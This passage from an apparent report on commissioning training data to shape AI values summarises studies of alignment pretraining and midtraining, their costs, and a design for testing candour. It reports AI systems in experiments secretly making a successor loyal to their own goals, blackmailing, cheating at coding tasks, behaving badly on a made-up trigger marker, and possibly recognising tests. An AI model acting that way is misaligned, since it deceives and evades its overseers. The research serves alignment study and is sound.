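Using several generating models reduces dependence on any one model's habits, but the models shouldn't be counted as fully independent authors. A developer can check how much diversity the extra models add by comparing 1,000 texts from one model with 1,000 from four models, 250 from each, all written to the same brief. If the two sets have about the same Vendi scores for both meaning and style, the extra models have added little diversity.

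## Choosing the stage of training

Once a developer has a varied set of texts, it has to decide when the model should learn from them. The £412 correction from the mistake-reporting brief could go into SFT as a request and a reply. The developer could also rewrite it as an incident report for midtraining, or scatter many such reports among the web pages used for pretraining. The choice affects how much text the developer needs, how easily later training undoes the effect, and how often the developer can try again, because changing the pretraining text means retraining the whole model.

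The character-selection hypothesis gives a rough idea of what each stage can do. Suppose again that a candid character admits a given mistake nine times in ten and an evasive one three times in ten. Each example of an admission then triples the odds that the assistant is the candid character:

odds after the example = odds before × (0.9 / 0.3)

Pretraining sets the starting odds. If they are 1 to 27, it takes three SFT examples in which the assistant admits a mistake to make the two characters equally likely. If they are 1 to 3, it takes only one. But an example in which the assistant hides a mistake divides the odds by seven (0.7 / 0.1), which cancels nearly two admissions. Real models need far more examples, but the arithmetic shows why good text in pretraining might help and why a few bad examples in SFT might override it.

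The stages also overlap in practice. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, has pointed out that a fair amount of the Olmo models' midtraining data resembles their SFT data.

### How quickly SFT sets a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues tested models repeatedly during post-training to find out when their values change. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, adapted from prompts in the PRISM dataset. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 92% agreement. Drift for each topic and stance is the average probability after training minus the average before.

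Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral answers about immigration by 38 points within the first 9% of SFT. The model went through the data three times, so it had seen only about a quarter of the examples by then. The other models also changed early and moved towards the stances in their data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

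Neither dataset was made to teach opinions about immigration, so a developer who adds commissioned texts to a general SFT dataset also has to consider the values in the rest of the dataset. The experiment measured only stated opinions, though, and a disposition such as admitting mistakes might take longer to learn.

Preference optimisation on standard pairs, in which the two responses express similar values, had less effect than SFT, though some changes were still sizeable. One method, SimPO, increased supportive answers about climate change by 27 points.

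The researchers then had a model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. When they marked the supportive responses as better, the drift towards supporting immigration was 0.53 with a method called DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and about zero with PPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that maximises

reward − β × (distance from the SFT model)

The second term keeps the model close to what it learned in SFT, and a smaller β allowed larger changes. DPO also uses the SFT model as a reference. When the researchers marked responses opposing immigration as better, DPO moved the model only partway toward them, because the SFT model rarely produced such responses.

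A useful pair for the mistake-reporting brief would therefore contain two replies of the same tone and length, one in which the model admits the exchange-rate error and one in which it corrects the total without mentioning the error.

Google DeepMind found that SFT matters a great deal in commercial models too. Its interpretability team applied SFT, but no later training, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. These models scored much like the released versions on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. All the models also had the same kind of pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

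### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues tested what earlier stages contribute by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added generated documents that made up about 1% of the text. These documents, which included news articles, lectures and film plots, showed an AI facing a high-stakes choice and explained why it rejected the alternative. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

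The test had 4,174 questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated documents from 2,671 questions and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
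|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the developer didn't have to remove anything first. Language models wrote all the added documents, so the result is evidence about the effect of the documents' purpose and content, not of human authorship.

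The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect therefore persisted through fairly standard post-training.

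Post-training, however, made the model trained on the good examples slightly worse, perhaps because the safety data used at that stage dealt mostly with harmful requests from users and not with AIs seeking power. More surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents later. One model received them only in midtraining, the last 9% of the base model's training. Another received them only in a short extra phase after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of text it had already seen. After post-training, the model given the documents throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only in the extra phase. The extra phase therefore gave most of the benefit with about a tenth as many added tokens. Before post-training, adding the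 documents late had a larger effect than including them throughout.

Adding the documents late also seemed to harm general ability less than adding them throughout training. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the model trained on ordinary text, 45% with documents added throughout and 47% with documents added late. On one test of easy science questions, the scores were 85%, 74% and 83%, in the same order. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

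The good documents didn't stop the models from misbehaving more generally when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned them on narrow sets of harmful advice.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Two-choice questions are very different from how people use models, and Tice and colleagues didn't test the long reinforcement learning that companies use to improve reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to test the method under more realistic conditions. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning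 on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller and all three did fairly well. That order did not hold in seven chat-based tests, which included tests of following OpenAI's published rules, deceiving users in situations taken from real conversations, and blackmail. Good and bad documents gave similar results on five of the seven. Good documents gave better results on blackmail, and bad ones gave better results on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

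On every chat test, both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither set. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of o4-mini |
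| Added documents | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
| Later training | SFT and preference optimisation, including safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chats and agent tasks, with reasoning before each answer |

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the apparent conflict. On the questions that both teams used, the documents moved the models in the same direction. OpenAI adds new evidence that this shift is a poor guide to how the models behave in a chat or an agent task. Reinforcement learning may also have weakened the effect, but the experiment changed too many things at once to show how much each mattered. OpenAI rewarded correct answers but not harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did reward harmless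 behaviour, and their documents had a more lasting effect.

OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misconduct, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly, may make the issue more prominent to the model and help it learn good behaviour later. This would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that documents about badly behaved AIs led to a better model after post-training. If OpenAI is right, some of the benefit of commissioned documents comes from their subject rather than the conduct they show. A developer could test this by commissioning a second set on the same subject in which the characters behave badly.

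Tice and colleagues called their method a minimum-viable implementation, so a better set of documents might have more effect on agents. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents demonstrating good behaviour or explaining a model's rules might work better than fictional scenarios.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), including members of both teams, used midtraining for a different purpose, to try to control what a model later learns from bad examples. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AIs may behave badly when a made-up marker is present, but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice, with the marker in the instructions, and tested it without the marker.

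The model midtrained on the documents gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that wasn't. On wider tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. Midtraining can therefore change what a large model learns from later examples. But the results didn't hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Skipping the documents and telling the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice was also at least as effective. O'Brien and colleagues don't think developers can rely on the method yet.

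### When later examples conflict with the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a more direct test of how long the effect of documents lasts. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter based on fairness, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

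In tests where the two choices differed, the models' behavior depended on the documents they had been trained on. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples showed an AI putting profit first, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time.

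The odds calculation may explain why so few examples had such a large effect. A fair character and a profit-seeking one would make the same choice in all the other examples, so those leave the odds unchanged. The 164 conflicting examples were the only ones in that stage that favoured either motive. Asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change, because it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

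This matters for the mistake-reporting brief because an ordinary SFT dataset may contain many replies with an error that the assistant never mentions. Each one is weak evidence that the assistant keeps quiet about its mistakes. Before paying for millions of tokens of documents about candour, a developer should look for such replies and correct or remove them.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that SFT didn't demonstrate. In another experiment, the SFT examples showed the model following five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised its compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, compliance with those two rose from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

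In a third model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. All these results come from a simple fictional task, mostly with one model trained per condition. They are a reason to doubt that documents alone will protect a value, but they don't show how strong the effect would be in a commercial model.

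### Moral comments throughout pretraining

If documents in midtraining are easy to override, starting earlier might make a value last longer. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding comments to one document in ten. They used a classifier to find the harmful documents in their 500-billion-token sample, then annotated all of these and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the model wouldn't associate moral judgement only with harm. They inserted the comments, which averaged 53 tokens, at random points in the documents, after a special marker that also introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

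They compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, at both stages, or not at all. The midtraining-only model was given the annotated documents again at that stage but learned only from the comments, so it trained on exactly the same tokens as the model that had the comments from the start. This makes the comparison better than Tice and colleagues', in which the early version had about ten times as much added text.

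Starting the comments early clearly affected the model's values. On moral dilemmas unlike the training data, the model with comments from the start chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the one with comments in midtraining. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. In a ranking of 16 values based on each model's choices, truthfulness and justice came first for this model, while learning and creativity came first for the models without early comments.

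All the models trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without them, and adding the comments in midtraining worked as well as or better than including them from the start. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training.

The wording of the comments mattered too. In tests with a smaller model, third-person comments and summaries of the documents did little to raise its score on the constitution. This is evidence that the benefit came from the first-person moral judgements and not just from extra well-written text. A language model wrote all the comments, so the result doesn't show whether comments by people would work better.

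The early comments still needed matching text later in training. When the researchers replaced the SFT answers written to follow the constitution with the original answers from public datasets, the advantage on moral dilemmas was mostly absent. A developer who commissions text for pretraining should therefore expect to commission SFT examples as well.

Some values carried over from pretraining alone. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked the model questions to which that article applied. The model still cited the article about a fifth as often as after full SFT, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

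They also trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models got worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but those with early comments still did better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks fell much more. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that share back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on values.

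### Whether an early start is worth it

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". This claim goes further than their evidence, which comes from small models and one main kind of post-training. It is also hard to reconcile with how quickly SFT changed models' stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, unless SFT only selected among outlooks the models had already learned. The character-selection hypothesis allows for that, but neither study tested it directly.

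The benefit of starting early may grow with model size. In the smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, starting early improved the results on moral dilemmas by only about 4 points over midtraining. But two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and even the larger model is far smaller than commercial models.

Tice and colleagues' results favour midtraining on practical grounds, since it brought most of the benefit with far less text. However, their tests were closer to the added documents than those of Minder and colleagues, who found that the advantage of starting early was largest on dilemmas their comments had never targeted. Midtraining might be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, while wider values may need longer exposure. A developer could test this by training some models early and others late on the same documents,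 then giving both groups the same unfamiliar dilemmas.

The best time to introduce safety data may also be partway through pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals from *Safety Pretraining* to a 1.7-billion-parameter model's training. They started after 0%, 20% or 60% of its 600 billion tokens, and used only safe web text before that. With ordinary methods of generating answers, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. After further training on mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best.

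Starting at 0% worked best only with the harmful-content marker and steering software from *Safety Pretraining*. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model needs time to learn what the marker means, whereas ordinary safety training may work better once the model has a basic grasp of language. A later start also meant fewer safety examples, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of timing. It also measured whether models gave harmful answers, and Minder and colleagues found that this responds differently from values.

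### Matching the stage to the text

These experiments support different uses for each stage. The amounts in the table are what the researchers used, and smaller amounts might also work.

| Stage | Most suitable use | Amount of added text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad values, when the developer is training a new model anyway | 2.7 to 5.5 billion tokens | An error in the brief is very hard to correct |
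| Midtraining | Explaining the reasons for a value before SFT shows it in practice | 41 to 500 million tokens | A few conflicting examples can override it |
| SFT | Showing the conduct itself | 3 million tokens in Anthropic's advice dataset | The other examples in the mix also teach values |
| Preference optimisation | Favouring one of two replies the model might already give | About 9,500 pairs | Pairs with similar values have little effect |

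The lowest figure for midtraining, 41 million tokens of documents, comes from the experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues on fear of being switched off. Anthropic reports that adding these documents gave better results than fine-tuning alone, whatever number of example chats the researchers used, from 1,250 to 80,000. They also needed fewer chats to reach a given result when they added the documents.

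The amount of text each training stage needs largely determines where a developer can use human writing. If contractors write 2,000 texts for the mistake-reporting brief, averaging 250 words each, they produce 500,000 words, or about 670,000 tokens. That is about one token in 75,000 of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, and the developer would need roughly 750 times as much to reach the 1% that Tice and colleagues used. Even 41 million tokens is about 31 million words, slightly more than the dataset that MIRI expected to take 20 author-years and never obtained. Contractors' texts therefore belong in SFT, and a model will nearly always have to write the documents for the earlier stages.

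A developer with a finished base model should start with SFT, because it can train on the 2,000 texts, find what went wrong and try again. If the model then admits mistakes in bookkeeping but not in unfamiliar work, the developer could generate documents that explain why candour matters, add them in midtraining and repeat the SFT. Adding data in pretraining makes sense mainly for a company that is about to train a new model and has already tested its brief in the later stages.

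The developer should also keep some of the contractors' texts for any later training. In Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, one old safety example for every 20 new ones was enough to restore most of what the models had lost. At that ratio, an update with 40,000 coding examples would use all 2,000 texts.

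## Working out what each source costs

The 2,000 texts for the mistake-reporting brief come to about 500,000 words. A developer can estimate what contractors would charge for them from four numbers:

cost per accepted word = hourly pay × (1 + overhead) / (words per hour × share accepted)

Overhead is what the developer pays on top of the writers' wages, such as the vendor's fee and the cost of reviewers' time. The formula follows the way vendors charge. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes the typical price of commissioned data as an hourly rate for experts plus the platform's charge for coordination and quality control.

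Suppose writers earn $50 an hour, overhead adds 50%, each writer produces 500 words an hour, and reviewers accept 75% of them. An hour then costs $75 and yields 375 usable words, so each usable word costs $0.20. If a token averages 0.75 words, a million tokens cost $150,000.

| Order | Tokens | Contractors' price | Writing time for 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief's 2,000 texts | 670,000 | $100,000 | Half a week |
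| As much as Anthropic's advice dataset | 3 million | $450,000 | 2 weeks |
| As much as OpenAI's midtraining test | 340 million | $51 million | 4 years |
| The most that Tice and colleagues added | 5.5 billion | $825 million | 70 years |

The times assume that each person works 15 hours a week, the midpoint of the 10 to 20 hours in Mercor's advertisement for generalists. They leave out recruitment and revisions. Hiring 2,000 people would cut the 70 years to seven, but the price would stay the same or rise.

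The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Assumption | Cheaper case | More expensive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 500 | 1,000: $0.10 a word | 125: $0.80 a word |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $35: $0.14 | $150: $0.60 |
| Share accepted | 75% | 90%: $0.17 | 50%: $0.30 |
| Overhead | 50% | 25%: $0.17 | 100%: $0.27 |

Writing speed matters most because it is the hardest to guess. At 500 words an hour, a 250-word text takes half an hour. A fluent writer might finish one in 15 minutes, while one who invents a plausible set of accounts, checks the arithmetic and rereads the brief might need two hours. A developer could measure writing speed by paying ten writers for a day and counting the words that pass review.

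### What writers earn

The $50 is close to the going rate. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates on 49 platforms, and a typical range of $35 to $150. Mercor offers its generalists $50 to $60 to write questions, answers and evaluation materials, which is similar to the work in the brief.

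Safety work tends to pay more. AITraining.jobs reports a median of $90 an hour for jobs in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and AI safety that are open to US residents, with platforms ranging from $50 to $150. At the median, the price per word rises to $0.36 and the brief's 2,000 texts cost $180,000.

Specialists can cost far more. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. At the top rate, an attorney who wrote as fast as the other writers would cost $400 per 250-word text. The mistake-reporting brief mostly needs people who know ordinary work, but a brief about legal or medical honesty might need a few specialists, perhaps to review texts by cheaper writers.

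These are advertised rates, so they may overstate what workers receive. They also leave out the platform's fee, which the buyer pays.

### Checking the estimate against real figures

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the lowest defensible price for human writing. They assumed that people type continuously at 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That gives about $0.002 a word, or $1,600 per million tokens, excluding overhead and rejected work. Their own paper would have taken about two hours to write at this speed, but they say in a footnote that it took considerably longer.

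They applied this price to the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, then compared the results with estimates of what the models cost to train, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. Their summary is that the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, but their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is higher, at 6,000 times. For three of the ten companies they examined, the data would have cost more than a year's revenue.

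Kandpal and Raffel use these figures to argue that developers should compensate the people whose writing they train on. The figures are replacement costs, meaning the cost of having people write the same amount of text again, and authors might accept much less for the use of text they have already written. But replacement cost is the right measure for a developer thinking of commissioning all of its training text. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would cost about $9.5 billion at the minimum-wage price and $885 billion at $0.20 a word.

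Good writing costs much more than the minimum. Kandpal and Raffel's method prices the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million, or $0.80 a word, on the 15th edition before printing. The slowest writer in the table above costs the same per word.

MIRI's offer for annotated stories falls between these prices, at $0.067 a word for the first runs and $0.033 for the later batch of 100. MIRI expected each 300,000-word run to take two months. Assuming that is about 330 working hours, the pace is about 900 words an hour, which pays about $60 an hour at the higher price. That hourly pay is close to today's median, so the low price per word comes mainly from the expected speed. MIRI said a run didn't need the quality of a published novel, while every text for the mistake-reporting brief has to meet a list of criteria.

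MIRI gave the prizes only for runs it accepted, so writers without other support bore the risk of rejection. If one run in four had been rejected, their average pay would have been $45 an hour. MIRI offered to share that risk with promising applicants by covering expenses upfront, including small salaries and money to hire writers, and deducting these costs only from prizes they won. MIRI closed the project without getting the full dataset, so its offer shows what one buyer was willing to pay, but not whether enough writers would accept it.

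### Pricing generated text

A similar formula works for text from a language model:

cost per million accepted tokens = price per million tokens × tokens processed per finished token / share kept

The middle term is there because a careful pipeline generates much more text than it keeps. Anthropic's pipeline for the advice dataset, for example, rewrites both the user's message and the reply. Suppose the model processes four tokens for each token in a finished text, the developer keeps half of the finished texts, and the model costs $20 per million tokens. A million accepted tokens then cost $160. These inputs are also assumptions, and using the same price for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes is a simplification. Generation can be cheaper. The grant money that Silverbook reports putting towards fiction works out at about $5 per million tokens.

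The exact price hardly affects the comparison. Even at $100 per million tokens processed, accepted text would cost $800 per million tokens, about 0.5% of the contractors' price.

Human review can easily cost more than generation. If two reviewers, each paid $50 an hour, both spend five minutes checking every 250-word text against the brief, review would cost $25,000 per million tokens. That would bring the cost of the 3-million-token set to about $75,000, still only a sixth of what contractors would charge to write it.

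For larger sets, a developer can review a random sample. Two people could check 1,000 texts for about $8,300, whatever the size of the dataset. If they found no faults, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the texts were faulty, provided the reviewers hadn't missed any. But a dataset of 5.5 billion tokens would contain about 16.5 million texts of this length, so nearly 50,000 could still be faulty. The developer would need automatic checks for any fault that could do harm at that rate.

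### Licence fees and settlements

Licence prices are harder to find. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* and found that 57 disclosed no price. The known prices include more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp, $60 million a year from Google to Reddit and $16 million a year from OpenAI to Dotdash Meredith, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

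Dividing these fees by the number of words would give a misleading price for training text. News Corp receives part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, and the fees may cover more than training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in such deals. Many publishers now want payment for articles that a chatbot summarises, and text used only in that way does not affect the model's dispositions.

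Book prices are clearer. HarperCollins licensed titles at $5,000 each, split equally with the authors. For a 70,000-word novel, that is about $0.07 a word, or $54,000 per million tokens. The price per word is about what MIRI offered for new writing, and a third of the assumed price for contractors. However, the developer usually gets non-exclusive use, and the novel wasn't written to show the behaviour the developer wants. If the developer wants examples of characters admitting mistakes, and only one page in fifty has one, the useful text costs over $3.50 a word.

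The best-known settlement works out to a similar figure, about $0.04 a word for a 70,000-word book. Under the $1.5 billion agreement, which a federal judge approved in July 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). But Anthropic is paying because it took copies from pirate websites. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, so the settlement is better evidence of the cost of careless sourcing than of the value of text for training.

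Buyers also have trouble judging what they are paying for. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox", in which a buyer has to examine data to assess it, but could then copy it. Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on samples to estimate how useful a dataset would be. A developer interested in values could test those models for conduct as well as skill, if small models show the behaviour. The problem is smaller with contractors, because the developer can order a few dozen texts before committing to thousands.

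Text with no licence fee can be expensive to search. The classifier in the earlier example selected about 232,000 GitHub threads, of which 2,200 fitted the brief. If people paid $50 an hour spent a minute on each thread, each suitable one would cost about $88 to find, compared with $50 for a new 250-word text from a contractor. A language model could search the threads for far less, but the developer would then depend on its judgement of which ones fit.

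### Comparing the sources

The prices for contractors and generated text use the assumptions above, and the price for licensed text uses the HarperCollins fee.

| Source | Price per million tokens | Fixed costs | Time to deliver | Cost of revising after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | Close to zero | Crawling, filtering, legal risk | Short if an archive already has it | Filtering again, with no way to order missing examples |
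| Public-domain or openly licensed text | No fee | Checking licences and searching | Short for an existing collection | Searching again or changing the mix |
| Licensed books | $54,000 | Negotiation and legal checks | As long as the negotiation takes | Dropping texts is free, but replacements need another licence |
| Contractors | $150,000 | Writing the brief, recruiting, training writers | 2 weeks of writing for 3 million tokens, plus recruitment | The full price of each replacement, plus the wait |
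| Generated text | $160 | Writing the brief, building the pipeline, $8,300 for each sample review | Probably days once the pipeline works | $160 again, plus another review |

Commissioning text for a purpose can be very cheap if a model writes it. Contractors and models can both write to the same brief, so the difference between $150,000 for contractors and $160 for a model is the price of human authorship.

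The last column matters because the first version of a dataset often fails. Suppose the test shows that the model confesses to mistakes it hasn't made, and the developer decides to increase the share of texts with no mistake from one in five to two in five. The developer then has to replace 400 of the 2,000 texts. Contractors would charge $20,000. A model would produce them for about $21, and two people could review them all for $3,300.

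### Costs outside the price per word

Experienced staff have to write the brief, read early drafts and decide what counts as a good example. This work costs roughly the same for 2,000 texts as for two million. Google DeepMind also spent many weeks without a positive result, which suggests that building a pipeline can take longer than running it.

Review could use up two-thirds of the overhead. At a 75% acceptance rate, writers must submit about 2,670 texts for 2,000 to be accepted. Two reviewers spending five minutes each on every submission would cost about $22,000 at $50 an hour. The 50% overhead provides $33,000, which leaves $11,000 for the vendor's fee and everything else. Paying reviewers half as much as writers, as the platform in Reboot's account did, would free another $11,000 but might make the reviews worse.

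Recruiting more writers adds to the cost but can be worth it. Suppose training each writer takes four paid hours and costs $300 with overhead. The bill for 2,000 texts is then $106,000 with 20 writers and $160,000 with 200. Under the earlier assumption about how similar one person's texts are, the smaller team provides the equivalent of about 183 independent texts and the larger team about 1,050. Each independent text costs about $580 from the smaller team and $150 from the larger one. A buyer who compares only the price per word would choose the smaller team, which is the worse value.

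Every revision also needs another training run and more tests. For SFT on a few thousand examples, these can cost less than writing the examples, but in pretraining they can cost far more. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates that GPT-4 cost tens of millions of dollars to train, while 5.5 billion tokens of generated text would cost about $880,000 under the assumptions here. If the brief is wrong, the developer loses far more money by repeating the run than by discarding the text.

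### What a budget can buy

With $100,000, a developer could order the brief's 2,000 texts from contractors. For the same money, it could generate about 570 million tokens, more than OpenAI used in its midtraining test, and check a sample of them. Many companies could therefore afford to have people write a complete SFT set, while midtraining and pretraining call for generated or existing text.

Training on the same text more than once would reduce the amount to buy. Kandpal and Raffel cite earlier research in which repeating data four times caused little loss of model quality. If that also held for dispositions, 85 million tokens used four times could replace 340 million, and contractors would charge about $13 million instead of $51 million. That is still a large sum for an experiment, and the model might learn the particular examples more than the behaviour.

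A dataset costs much less if people write only short descriptions and a model expands them into full texts. Workers in many occupations could describe 2,000 mistakes they have seen, in 100 words each, for $40,000. A model could then write four or five texts from each description to produce 3 million tokens. Generating the texts and reviewing a sample would bring the total to about $49,000, roughly a ninth of the contractors' price for the whole set.

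Expanding the same descriptions to 340 million tokens would cost only about $54,000 more, but the model would have to write about 500 texts from each one, so most of the added money would pay for retellings of the same mistakes. A developer would probably do better to spend that money on 2,700 more descriptions.

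## Testing whether the data changed the model

Before paying contractors to write the 2,000 texts, a developer needs to know whether the texts would make the model report its mistakes, and whether generated texts would work equally well. The developer can't find this out by comparing the model before and after training, because almost any further training changes how a model behaves.

### Six copies of one model

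A better experiment would train six copies of the same base model on the same general SFT data. Five would also train on an extra set of 670,000 tokens, the amount ordered for the mistake-reporting brief. All six would then get the same later training.

| Extra training text | What it contains | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the general SFT data | That the model would have reported its mistakes anyway |
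| Neutral | Contractors' replies to ordinary requests, with no mistake involved | That any well-written replies would have had the same effect |
| Licensed | Existing passages in which somebody reports an unnoticed mistake | That a developer could have selected existing text instead |
| Contractors' | Texts that people write to the brief | That the effect depends on having a model write the text |
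| Generated | Texts that a model writes to the same brief | That the effect depends on human authors |
| Opposite | Texts in which the assistant hides its mistake | That the subject of mistakes matters more than the conduct shown |

The neutral set is needed because ordinary training data may make a model more honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained two Qwen models on data designed to produce honest answers. Its control, a general set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, also led to high honesty scores. The neutral set here should have the same format and length as the texts written to the brief, unlike the snippets in the PALMS control.

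Licensed text is the hardest to match. A newspaper correction isn't a reply to a request, so a model would have to write a plausible request for each passage. Training could then count prediction errors only in the passage. The passages would still read like a newspaper, so if the copy trained on them did worse, their format might be the reason.

A model can produce the opposite set by rewriting the generated replies so that the assistant corrects the March total without saying so. OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes helped as much as those about well-behaved ones, so a copy of the model trained on this set might also report more mistakes. The developer should keep that copy away from users.

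The developer should give the contractors and the model the same 2,000 situations, so that the two sets differ only in who wrote the replies. The same reviewers should check both sets without knowing who wrote each reply. The replies should also be similar in length, because the brief allows 60 to 250 words and people might average 100 while the model averages 230. The contractors need to write their replies without a chatbot.

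### What to test

The easiest test uses situations like those in the training text, such as mistakes in bookkeeping or translation, but written by people whose work is not in the training data. A harder test uses mistakes with software, which the brief excluded, and related behavior, such as admitting that a source is doubtful.

Testers should also give the model real tools on an isolated computer. They could ask it to tidy a folder, start the test just after the log shows that it deleted the wrong file, and check whether its final message to the user mentions the file. Tests without tools can't replace this one. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to chats used in reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on their blackmail and sabotage tests, even though no chat required a tool.

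To test whether any change lasts, the developer would train each copy on something unrelated, such as 40,000 coding examples, and repeat the tests. The developer should also check each copy's general ability and how often it refuses harmless requests. The tests should include tasks the model does correctly, to measure how often it confesses to mistakes it hasn't made. Otherwise, a model that apologises after every task would get a perfect score.

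A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that its midtraining experiment didn't control for this. One of its tests uses more natural material, in which the model writes only the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A developer could do the same with conversations in which an earlier model made a mistake that the user missed. If the model reports mistakes in invented scenarios but not in these conversations, it may be recognising the invented ones as tests.

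Developers usually use another model to mark the thousands of replies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found a correlation of only about 0.6 between a model's scores for "evilness" and human scores. A marker that prefers machine-written prose could also favour the copy trained on generated text. A checklist leaves less room for taste, because the marker checks whether the reply names the mistake, explains its effect and says what to do. People should still mark a random sample without knowing which copy wrote each reply.

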